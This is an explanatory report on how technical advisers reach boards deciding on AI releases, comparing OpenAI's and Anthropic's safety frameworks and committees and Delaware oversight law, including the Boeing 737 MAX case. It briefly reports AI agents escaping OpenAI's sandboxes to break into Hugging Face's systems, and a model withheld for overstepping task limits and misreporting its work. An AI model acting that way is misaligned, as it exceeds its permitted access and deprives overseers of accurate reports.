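# How technical advisers influence board-level decisions to deploy AI

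## Who decides whether an AI system is deployed, and who advises them?

An organisation deploys an AI system when it puts the system to use, either among its own staff (internal deployment) or with customers and the public (external deployment, or release). In a company, the authority to do this starts with the board of directors, who oversee the business and appoint its chief executive. Directors seldom know the system in detail. The people who do, such as the engineers who built it or the researchers who tested it, usually have no power to release it or hold it back. They act as technical advisers, people whose expertise informs a deployment decision that someone else makes. An adviser may be an employee, a committee member or an outside specialist. Most of the public evidence on how such advice works comes from the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose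 AI systems, and much of it comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### What boards decide and what they delegate

A typical board meets several times a year, and most of its members have other jobs. It approves the company's strategy and budget, can dismiss the chief executive, and reserves a few decisions for itself, usually on matters such as large acquisitions and new share issues. It delegates the rest to the chief executive, who passes much of it to the heads of research, product and security. Launching a product is normally a delegated decision. The directors then oversee it by asking for reports, questioning the managers who wrote them, and intervening if they think management has got something badly wrong.

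AI releases mostly follow this pattern, largely for practical reasons. Releases are frequent. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, according to the journalist Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), had planned to release the next version in October. A board that meets quarterly would have to call a special meeting for each such decision, and would then rely on evidence from management's own staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the chief executive or a designee makes the final "go/no-go" decision and accepts whatever risk remains after safeguards. The board may reverse that decision, but it depends largely on what the company tells it to judge whether it should. OpenAI has stated that company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major releases.

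The framework dates from April 2025, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it. The company's directors have more formal power over releases than the 2025 text suggests. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allow a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board to halt a release.

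Companies that buy AI systems face a different problem, because the seller has most of the technical knowledge. Nada Kakabadse and Andrew Kakabadse, two professors of governance writing in Board Agenda, imagine a board that approves a recruitment tool. The vendor has assured the directors that the tool was rigorously tested, the lawyers have reviewed the contract, and the compliance team has confirmed that everyone followed the procedure. Six months later the tool appears to be filtering out candidates from particular backgrounds, and nobody on the board can explain why they thought it was the right system to use. The article gives no figures on how often this happens. In their example, each adviser answered a legitimate question, but none had the job of asking what the system was built to favour, a gap that a company could easily miss.

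### The stages at which advice can matter

A model's release is a late point for advisers to start. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Its examples of earlier decisions that can make release hard to avoid are which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

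During research, developers train and test the model in sandboxes, sealed computing environments meant to isolate it from the outside world. Advice at this stage concerns how to contain the model and whether to continue training it, and can matter a great deal even when no release is near. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of OpenAI's sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Whether any director knew of this at the time is not public, and a board that reviewed only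 proposed releases would have had no reason to ask.

In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, including writing the company's own software. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to complete what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls a blocking alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model keeps to its developers' intentions. Outsiders see less of internal deployment than of external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies to externally deployed models but only in some cases to internal ones.

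When a developer considers releasing an AI system externally, advisers may argue over whether to release it, who gets access, which functions to switch on, and what monitoring to run. Their work continues after release, as users find weaknesses that the tests missed and other developers' models change the risk. OpenAI has committed to deciding every six months whether the published risk report for its most capable models needs an update, and to revising the report sooner if, for instance, a serious incident undermines its conclusions.

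It is harder to tell who can withdraw a model. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI studied public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), they found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit ends, but none that can withdraw the model. A company may well have assigned that power privately, but an outside expert who thought a model should be withdrawn would still not know whom to persuade.

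### Who the advisers are

Evaluation and safety staff work most directly with the evidence. They test what a model can do and how it behaves, and write the reports that most later advice relies on. Companies rename and reorganize these teams often enough that job titles don't reliably show who does this work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

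A chief scientist has easier access to the chief executive than a tester does, but is usually in a more awkward position, having often led the research that produced the model under review. Security staff advise on theft, misuse and whether a sandbox will contain the model. Lawyers and compliance officers advise on what the company must do or disclose. OpenAI lets both groups, along with its heads of safety systems and preparedness, propose changes to its governance framework.

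Internal committees collect this evidence and turn it into a single recommendation. A management committee may be called a board even though no directors sit on it. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, quotes one company's plan for a "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of four managers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel.

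Expert directors both advise and decide. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He wrote that he hoped to provide expertise there (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). A director like him can explain a test result to colleagues and then vote with them on the committee's decision.

Outside advisers range from a biologist who gives an opinion on one set of results to embedded evaluators, who come from other organisations and work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations in November 2026.

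### A scale of authority

Advisers who read the same report may have very different powers over what happens next. The table lists their positions from weakest to strongest.

| Step | What the adviser can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn the evidence or the decision, with no set opportunity to respond | Employees at OpenAI may request a summary of a model's test results |
| Being consulted | Give a view when someone asks for it | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, may seek an opinion from a specialist in biological risk |
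| Recommending | Give formal advice, which the decision-maker may reject | The same group recommends whether to deploy a model, and the chief executive decides |
| Having to sign off | Approve a step that cannot go ahead without that approval | A named officer signs off temporary use of a model before an audit ends, in the disclosures that Help Net Security describes |
| Holding a veto | Stop a step that others have already approved | The OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release |

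A body that makes recommendations has a more secure role than an expert who is consulted. A consulted expert depends on an invitation, and OpenAI says only that it "may" ask for outside input. A recommending body has a recognised place in the process but is not guaranteed a hearing. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by delaying its recommendation.

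A release that requires someone's sign-off cannot go ahead until that person approves it. A veto stops a release only if the person holding it hears about the release and objects in time. A part-time director with a veto may therefore have less practical control than a full-time security officer whose sign-off the launch team needs.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires someone who can stop a step, and that a right to warn or recommend is not enough. Their model is a rocket launch, where the launch team asks every station in turn and one "no-go" holds the countdown. This is a sound definition of control but would be a poor definition of influence, because a chief executive may follow a trusted scientist who has no formal rights, and a committee may hold a veto for years without using it.

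### What counts as influence, and why it is hard to see

Advice has influence when it changes a deployment decision, its timing or its conditions, compared with what would have happened without it. OpenAI's releases in the late summer of 2026 offer a likely example of each. The timing changed in August, when the company slowed development of GPT-6 Astra after tests could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of skill at cyberattack, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also set a condition on access, announcing that only a small group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. In late September the company decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra at all. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying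 within the limits of its task and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Under this definition, advisers can have influence by supporting a plan to go ahead as well as by supporting a delay. The responders who saw no need to stop the June evaluation may have had as much influence as any tester who asked for a delay. Advice that only confirms what management already intended has no influence, even if the reassurance is useful.

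Outsiders can rarely make the comparison that the definition requires, because companies do not publish their deliberations. After the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee, declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power to delay or block a release, the news agency UNB reported. In 2026, testifying in the Musk v. Altman trial, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, points out that the dates and reasons are still not public. A list of formal interventions could badly understate the committee's influence, since it apparently slowed more releases by asking questions than by using its stated power.

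Influence is also hard to see when people adjust their proposals to the response they expect. An engineer who expects managers to reject a three-month delay may ask for two weeks, and the record will then show that management accepted the recommendation in full. A product team that expects the safety committee to object may add safeguards before the committee meets, and the committee will then appear to have had no effect on the release, even though the team changed it because of the committee. Political scientists call these anticipated reactions. They make a high rate of accepted advice very hard to interpret, because it could mean that advisers are powerful or that they have learned to leave out advice that would be rejected.

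Most delays have more than one possible cause. When OpenAI slowed Astra, its evaluators had an alarming result, but the Preparedness Framework already required a slowdown in response to such a result, so some of the credit may belong to whoever wrote that rule. The company had also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in less than three weeks earlier, and Axios noted that the US government was working out a process for evaluating models before their release. Any one of these might have been enough to cause the delay. The decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is a little clearer because the commercial pressure was mostly against it. Jackson mentions customers who threatened to move to Anthropic and a developer event the day after the news broke. That pressure makes it more likely that the test results were an important reason for the decision. But Jackson also expected some people to see the announcement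 as a bid for publicity, and a company under that much scrutiny had its reputation to consider.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Before acting on each important decision, companies would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided. They would also publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. The researchers consider this number more informative than a count of vetoes, and it comes close to measuring influence as defined above. But it would leave out plans that a team changed before anyone could challenge them, and a company could inflate it by recording trivial objections and accepting them.

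## Through which formal channels does technical advice reach the top of an AI company?

The official route for advice is largely public, though its influence is hard to observe. The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess severe risks and what they require before deployment. An outsider can trace a test result through a framework to find out who must report on it, who receives the report, who decides, and who can reverse the decision.

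In August 2026, OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra after a result left the company unable to rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at the lower level, High, makes known kinds of severe harm considerably more likely, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still in development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

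### From the test to the Safety Advisory Group

Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best software tools available, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

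Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how they should be interpreted. The framework does not specify which team writes the report. Constantin dates the disputed break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team to July 2026. If it happened, it came weeks before the Astra results, and the people who knew the tests best may have been reporting to different managers by then.

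The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers both the scores and how sound the tests were. It can recommend safeguards if it finds that the model has crossed a threshold, recommend no further action if it finds that the model has not, or ask for more evidence through what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which may include attacks by human experts, evaluations by outsiders or laboratory studies. With Astra, the first round of evaluations was inconclusive. OpenAI ran more before it announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so.

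When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in the proposed deployment, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. SAG may then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms of release.

SAG can only make recommendations about the release itself, but it has a little authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The decision about coverage could matter a good deal, because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report.

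OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms and may reappoint them. SAG therefore reports to the person whose launch plans it reviews. Its chair has the final say within the group, so one appointee can decide what it advises. OpenAI also asks SAG to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable request, but it means that the advisers weigh the disruption a delay would cause before the chief executive weighs it again, so a request for more time may already be a compromise when it reaches the chief executive.

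### The chief executive's decision

SAG sends its recommendation and reasons to the chief executive or designee, who decides on the release and controls the resources for any extra work on safeguards. If a new risk develops quickly, the company can ask SAG for an urgent review, and the group's chair is expected to work with leadership on an immediate response.

OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A test result that would previously have required a certain safeguard might therefore no longer require it, even if the model has not changed.

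In Astra's case, the advisers were working with a part of the framework that OpenAI had left unfinished. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The rule for a model at that level was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the early Astra evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest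 training run on 28 August. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, describing it as the most capable model it had deployed broadly.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it already needed them. The safeguards were substantial and included isolated test environments, restricted network access, extra monitoring and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Improvised safeguards may also be good ones. But SAG has to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and if its members had disagreed with the chief executive about Astra, they could not have appealed to a published standard for Critical models.

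OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version is still the best public account of how technical advice reaches the top of the company. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called that version the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The board and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision and order a different course. Its main channel for technical advice is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can review decisions and demand reports from management. The committee has become more independent. When the board formed it in 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and the directors leading it included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024), who was therefore helping to oversee safety decisions for which he was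 responsible.

In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were a technology founder, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee had already examined the launch criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month.

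The same announcement promised the SSC "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, in addition to briefings from company leadership. If the committee heard only from leadership, the people who had decided to release a model would also choose which evidence the directors saw. The announcement does not specify whether staff can request a meeting or must wait for an invitation.

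The committee's formal position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its investors' interests against a wider public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, and it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after securing 20 concessions, set out in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. According to Not For Private Gain, the SSC may also oversee the company's safety and security practices and require it to reduce a risk by measures short of halting a release.

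The agreements also require the company's directors, on safety and security questions, to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. This should help technical advisers, because a director who hears that a delay would lose the company a large contract must, at least on paper, disregard the shareholders' loss. Directors could still argue that revenue serves the mission by paying for research, so the rule probably excludes less than it seems to.

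It is less clear how the committee's power works from day to day. Not For Private Gain describes it as an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. If that is literally correct, a release would have to wait for the committee's approval, which gives the committee more power than if it had to notice a bad decision and step in. Kolter's testimony offers some support for this reading, since he spoke of the committee asking for more data "prior to final review", which suggests that it routinely examines at least some models. But OpenAI has not published the contractual wording, the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or an explanation of what it counts as a safety and security matter. An engineer concerned about a military contract, for example, could not tell from public documents whether the SSC has authority over it.

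There is also no clear public route for news of an incident to reach the committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises a response plan in which staff assess how serious an incident is, notify the appropriate internal teams, investigate, and report to outside authorities where the law requires it. The summary includes no step for informing the SSC. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, but this involves the directors only after the failure. The Capabilities Report would not have filled this gap, because it is meant to inform a decision about a model, not to report what goes wrong during a test.

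#### Two boards with mostly the same members

The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company depends on its directors being willing to overrule the company, but nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. In September 2026, Kolter was the only exception that Not For Private Gain could identify. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. The Foundation also appointed two new directors to both boards, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Both companies are significant OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain regards as a possible conflict of interest.

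Directors who sit on both boards already know the company's plans, so an adviser has less to explain to them. But an adviser who fails to persuade them at the company will face mostly the same people when taking the warning to the Foundation. The agreements tried to reduce this problem with two requirements. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation's board had to have a second director who didn't also sit on the company's board, and directors who sat on both had to receive yearly training on their separate duties to each.

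Paul Christiano's appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second director, because the OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can follow the company's discussions without sharing responsibility for its decisions. He also knows the technical work unusually well for a director, having led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He remains an adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI.

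In his personal statement, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. The committee now has at least one member who can follow a researcher's technical argument about a worrying result and who takes the danger seriously. However, Christiano has only one vote, and his appointment is too recent to show whether the committee will act differently.

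He also doesn't resolve the question of staffing. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full time to help the Foundation oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired grant-making staff and the agreements require the company to provide the personnel the Foundation reasonably needs. Without staff, the SSC's part-time members can ask management hard questions about a Safeguards Report but would struggle to repeat an analysis, go through the raw test data or check over several months that the company did what it promised. The criticism comes from a campaign group that opposed much of the restructuring, and it relies on an absence of public evidence. OpenAI could easily answer it by saying how many people work for the committee.

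OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the European Union, has its own board, which oversees the most serious risks for the purposes of European law. OpenAI has committed to presenting material changes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to both this board and the SSC. Changes in how the company assesses risk therefore have a defined route to both groups of directors, but a single alarming result goes through SAG and the chief executive.

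### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 replaced most of the policy's text in February 2026. As of July, the latest version in the company's public log was 3.3, which took effect on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026).

An assessment from that same February shows why the rewrite matters to advisers. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this uncertainty, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. If Anthropic had found that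 the model crossed the threshold, the policy would have required it to make an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also no longer commits to making an affirmative case, and instead recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" at this stage. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, though version 3.1 clarified that it is still free to pause.

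Anthropic (2026) defends the change by arguing that tests often cannot show whether a model has passed a fixed threshold, and that one company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels alone. Williams and Freund, who publish with the governance institute GovAI, report a further reason. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. The stricter the consequence, the more pressure evaluators would face to report that the model fell just short. The new policy should relieve some of that pressure, but it also removes a rule that evaluators could have invoked against a reluctant manager. They must now persuade the manager on the merits.

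#### Risk Reports and the Responsible Scaling Officer

The main document in Anthropic's current process is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers all publicly deployed models, and internally deployed models that could pose significant additional risks. The report must explain how the models' capabilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together, estimate the overall risk, and give the company's reasons for going ahead. Version 3.3 refined the rules for updates between reports, which matter when a result for a single model arrives just after a report is published.

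Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's scaling policy. Staff can report possible violations to the company anonymously, and a third party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Employees with regular security clearance receive the Risk Reports without redactions, so an evaluator among them can check whether a report describes the tests fairly. This is harder at OpenAI, where employees may request a summary.

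There is some public evidence that Anthropic checks its own compliance. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try a task several times and counting the best attempt. It judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk. A test without such techniques can make a model look weaker than it is, which misleads everyone who later reads the result.

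Management seems to decide on ordinary releases. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, which implies that version 3.0 contained no such rule. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that can elect a majority of the board, must approve a Risk Report only if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what already exists. For example, tests might show that a new Claude model could help a chemist make a dangerous weapon when a rival's model already offers the same help. If Anthropic argued that its release would therefore make little difference, it would need both bodies' approval.

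Requiring approval here is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find "others are doing it anyway" an attractive argument. But the safeguard is weakened because management prepares the report and so has the first say on whether the decision relies on marginal risk at all. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still justify deployment. Its technical staff could then win the argument about the danger without stopping the release.

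#### The Trust and the board's new committee

Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the LTBT a more direct role in technical advice. Under version 3.0, an external review of a Risk Report was compulsory only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic itself considered the report significantly redacted, so the company had a large say in whether anyone would check its work. The Trust can now request a review whether or not those conditions are met, and it approves the reviewers Anthropic selects. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust depends on these briefings to know when to request a review.

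The Trust also holds a special class of shares that lets it elect most of Anthropic's directors, so it could respond to bad safety decisions by changing who sits on the board. That might affect the next several releases, but it is too slow to be of much use against one that is only days away. The SSC at OpenAI, by contrast, can halt a particular release but does not itself choose the company's directors.

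Anthropic disclosed another channel in the filing for its share offering, a safety and risk committee of the board. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to a Reuters report on KSL. Unlike Kolter and Christiano on the SSC, neither comes from AI research. Narasimhan's industry has long had to decide whether products are safe enough to sell, and that experience may be as useful as knowing how a model works. But the committee will need somebody to explain the test results, and the report does not say whether the committee has its own advisers or what it is allowed to decide.

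The filing also shows that the seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, such as electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominations and corporate governance committee. The stock exchange usually requires this committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls the board. An adviser who lost an argument with the company's executives could appeal to the directors, but those executives helped choose some of them.

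### How the companies compare

OpenAI gives its advisers access through a standing committee that must consider each covered deployment, while Anthropic relies more on a periodic report that many people can read. There is little public evidence of anyone using these channels at either company.

| Channel | Adviser | Recipient | Decision right | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | Senior staff, using evaluators' reports | Chief executive or designee | The recipient makes the release decision | Astra's Critical designation, a judgement that the framework assigns to the group |
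| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI | Company leadership, with some contact with safety staff | Directors of the Foundation | The committee can halt a release | The chair's testimony about two formal requests for delay |
| Risk Report, Anthropic | Company staff | Management, and in marginal-risk cases the board and the LTBT | Both bodies must approve the report in those cases | A first report in February 2026 |
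| Briefings to the LTBT, Anthropic | The company, and outside reviewers if the Trust asks for them | Trustees | The Trust can request a review and approve the reviewers | The policy log to May 2026 lists the powers but no occasion of their use |

Other developers describe their channels in less detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 review of twelve companies' policies, scored each company on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company had a senior executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI earned no comparable credit, despite OpenAI's elaborate committee. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal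 auditors, who could check for the board whether management had followed its own procedure.

The researchers assessed board oversight as one part of risk governance, together with decision-making, advisory functions, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% for governance. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in any other part of the study. Most of what the researchers looked for is therefore already a commitment at one company or another, which suggests that weak governance is not mainly a technical problem. Most of the frameworks also left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, so an engineer could read the whole policy without learning whom to convince.

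Scores like these measure what companies have written down. The researchers acknowledge that a documented commitment may not reflect actual practice, that they checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could earn credit for a risk officer whom the chief executive ignores, or miss out on credit even though its chief scientist talks to the directors every week. Important powers may also appear in other documents. For instance, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework omits the SSC's right to halt a release. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, which had the study's highest overall score, 34%, rewrote its policy about two months after the study appeared.

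## What does the law require a board to hear?

Companies designed most of the channels described so far for themselves. American law does not generally entitle an engineer to address the board before a release. It mainly requires directors to make an honest effort to learn about the most serious risks in their business, and lets them choose how.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so the basic rules for their directors come from that state's courts. Cases are usually derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for losses the directors caused. This law is hard for technical advisers to use, because a safety researcher has no claim of their own if the directors refuse to listen, and shareholders normally sue only after something has gone badly wrong.

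### The duty of oversight

In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, reasoned that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information reaches them about problems like those at Caremark, a healthcare company whose payments to doctors led to a federal indictment and cost it about $250 million. Delaware lawyers name the duty after the company. Directors can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring its warnings.

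In either case shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duties. Even gross negligence is not enough. A board that misreads a safety report or picks the wrong remedy is not liable if it was honestly trying. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Judge Morgan Zurn quoted those words in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), then allowed shareholders to proceed against Boeing's directors.

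The Delaware Supreme Court had made such cases somewhat easier in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned listeria in the plants of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker. Three people died and the company recalled all its products, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Food safety was central to the business, but the board had no committee for it, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers gave the directors favourable information and withheld more worrying reports. The court held that the company's nominal compliance with federal food regulations did not amount to monitoring by the board, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019) explains.

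The court was judging whether the board had tried to set up a reporting system, and WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019) stresses that Delaware judges do not assess afterwards how well such a system worked. Severe risks from its models are presumably as central to a frontier AI developer as listeria is to an ice-cream maker, so its directors need some regular way to hear about them. But they could probably satisfy the duty by hearing the chief executive's summary of a test, without ever meeting the people who ran it.

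### What Boeing's directors did not hear

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. The shareholders' suit was settled before trial, so Zurn's account of events rests on their allegations and the company records they had obtained.

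Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011. According to three people at the meeting, no director asked what the larger engines would mean for safety. The board then authorized the chief executive to settle the final design without further approval.

The engineers' doubts reached management but not the board. In 2013 they proposed a feature to detect a false reading from the sensor, and managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing's analysis found that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but the analysts assumed that pilots would need only four. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the factory wrote that his "internal warning bells" were going off and that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft.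 When he told a superior that he had seen the military shut down operations over much smaller safety problems, the superior replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

Boeing had an internal body for safety concerns, the Safety Review Board, but middle managers ran it and it had no link to the directors. None of the directors' five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. The chief executive's monthly report covered business performance and competitors.

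The first crash changed little. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before writing to the directors, then told them that the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. The US aviation regulator estimated that, unless Boeing changed the software, the fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing reached the same conclusion, but management did not brief the directors on the danger. One director forwarded Muilenburg a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article about MCAS, and he told the board that the article was false. The directors first met about the crash 25 days after it happened, on an optional call. In February 2019, two weeks before the second crash, they decided to put off any investigation until the regulators had finished.

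Zurn allowed the claim to proceed on both grounds. The directors had apparently set up no system for reporting on aircraft safety, and they had ignored the first crash, a warning that reached them anyway. Bad faith is usually the hardest part to show, but here the evidence came from the directors' own words. Five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins, a director, proposed that the board spend a whole meeting on quality. He later recalled that every board meeting at another company, Medtronic, had begun with product safety. David Calhoun, the lead director, told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft, neither of which was true. Zurn inferred that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

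### What changed at Boeing

The board made some of the important changes itself in 2019, and others came from the settlement that the court approved in 2022.

| What reaches the directors | Before the changes | After the changes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee review | No committee had responsibility for aircraft safety | A permanent Aerospace Safety Committee oversees it | The board, August 2019 |
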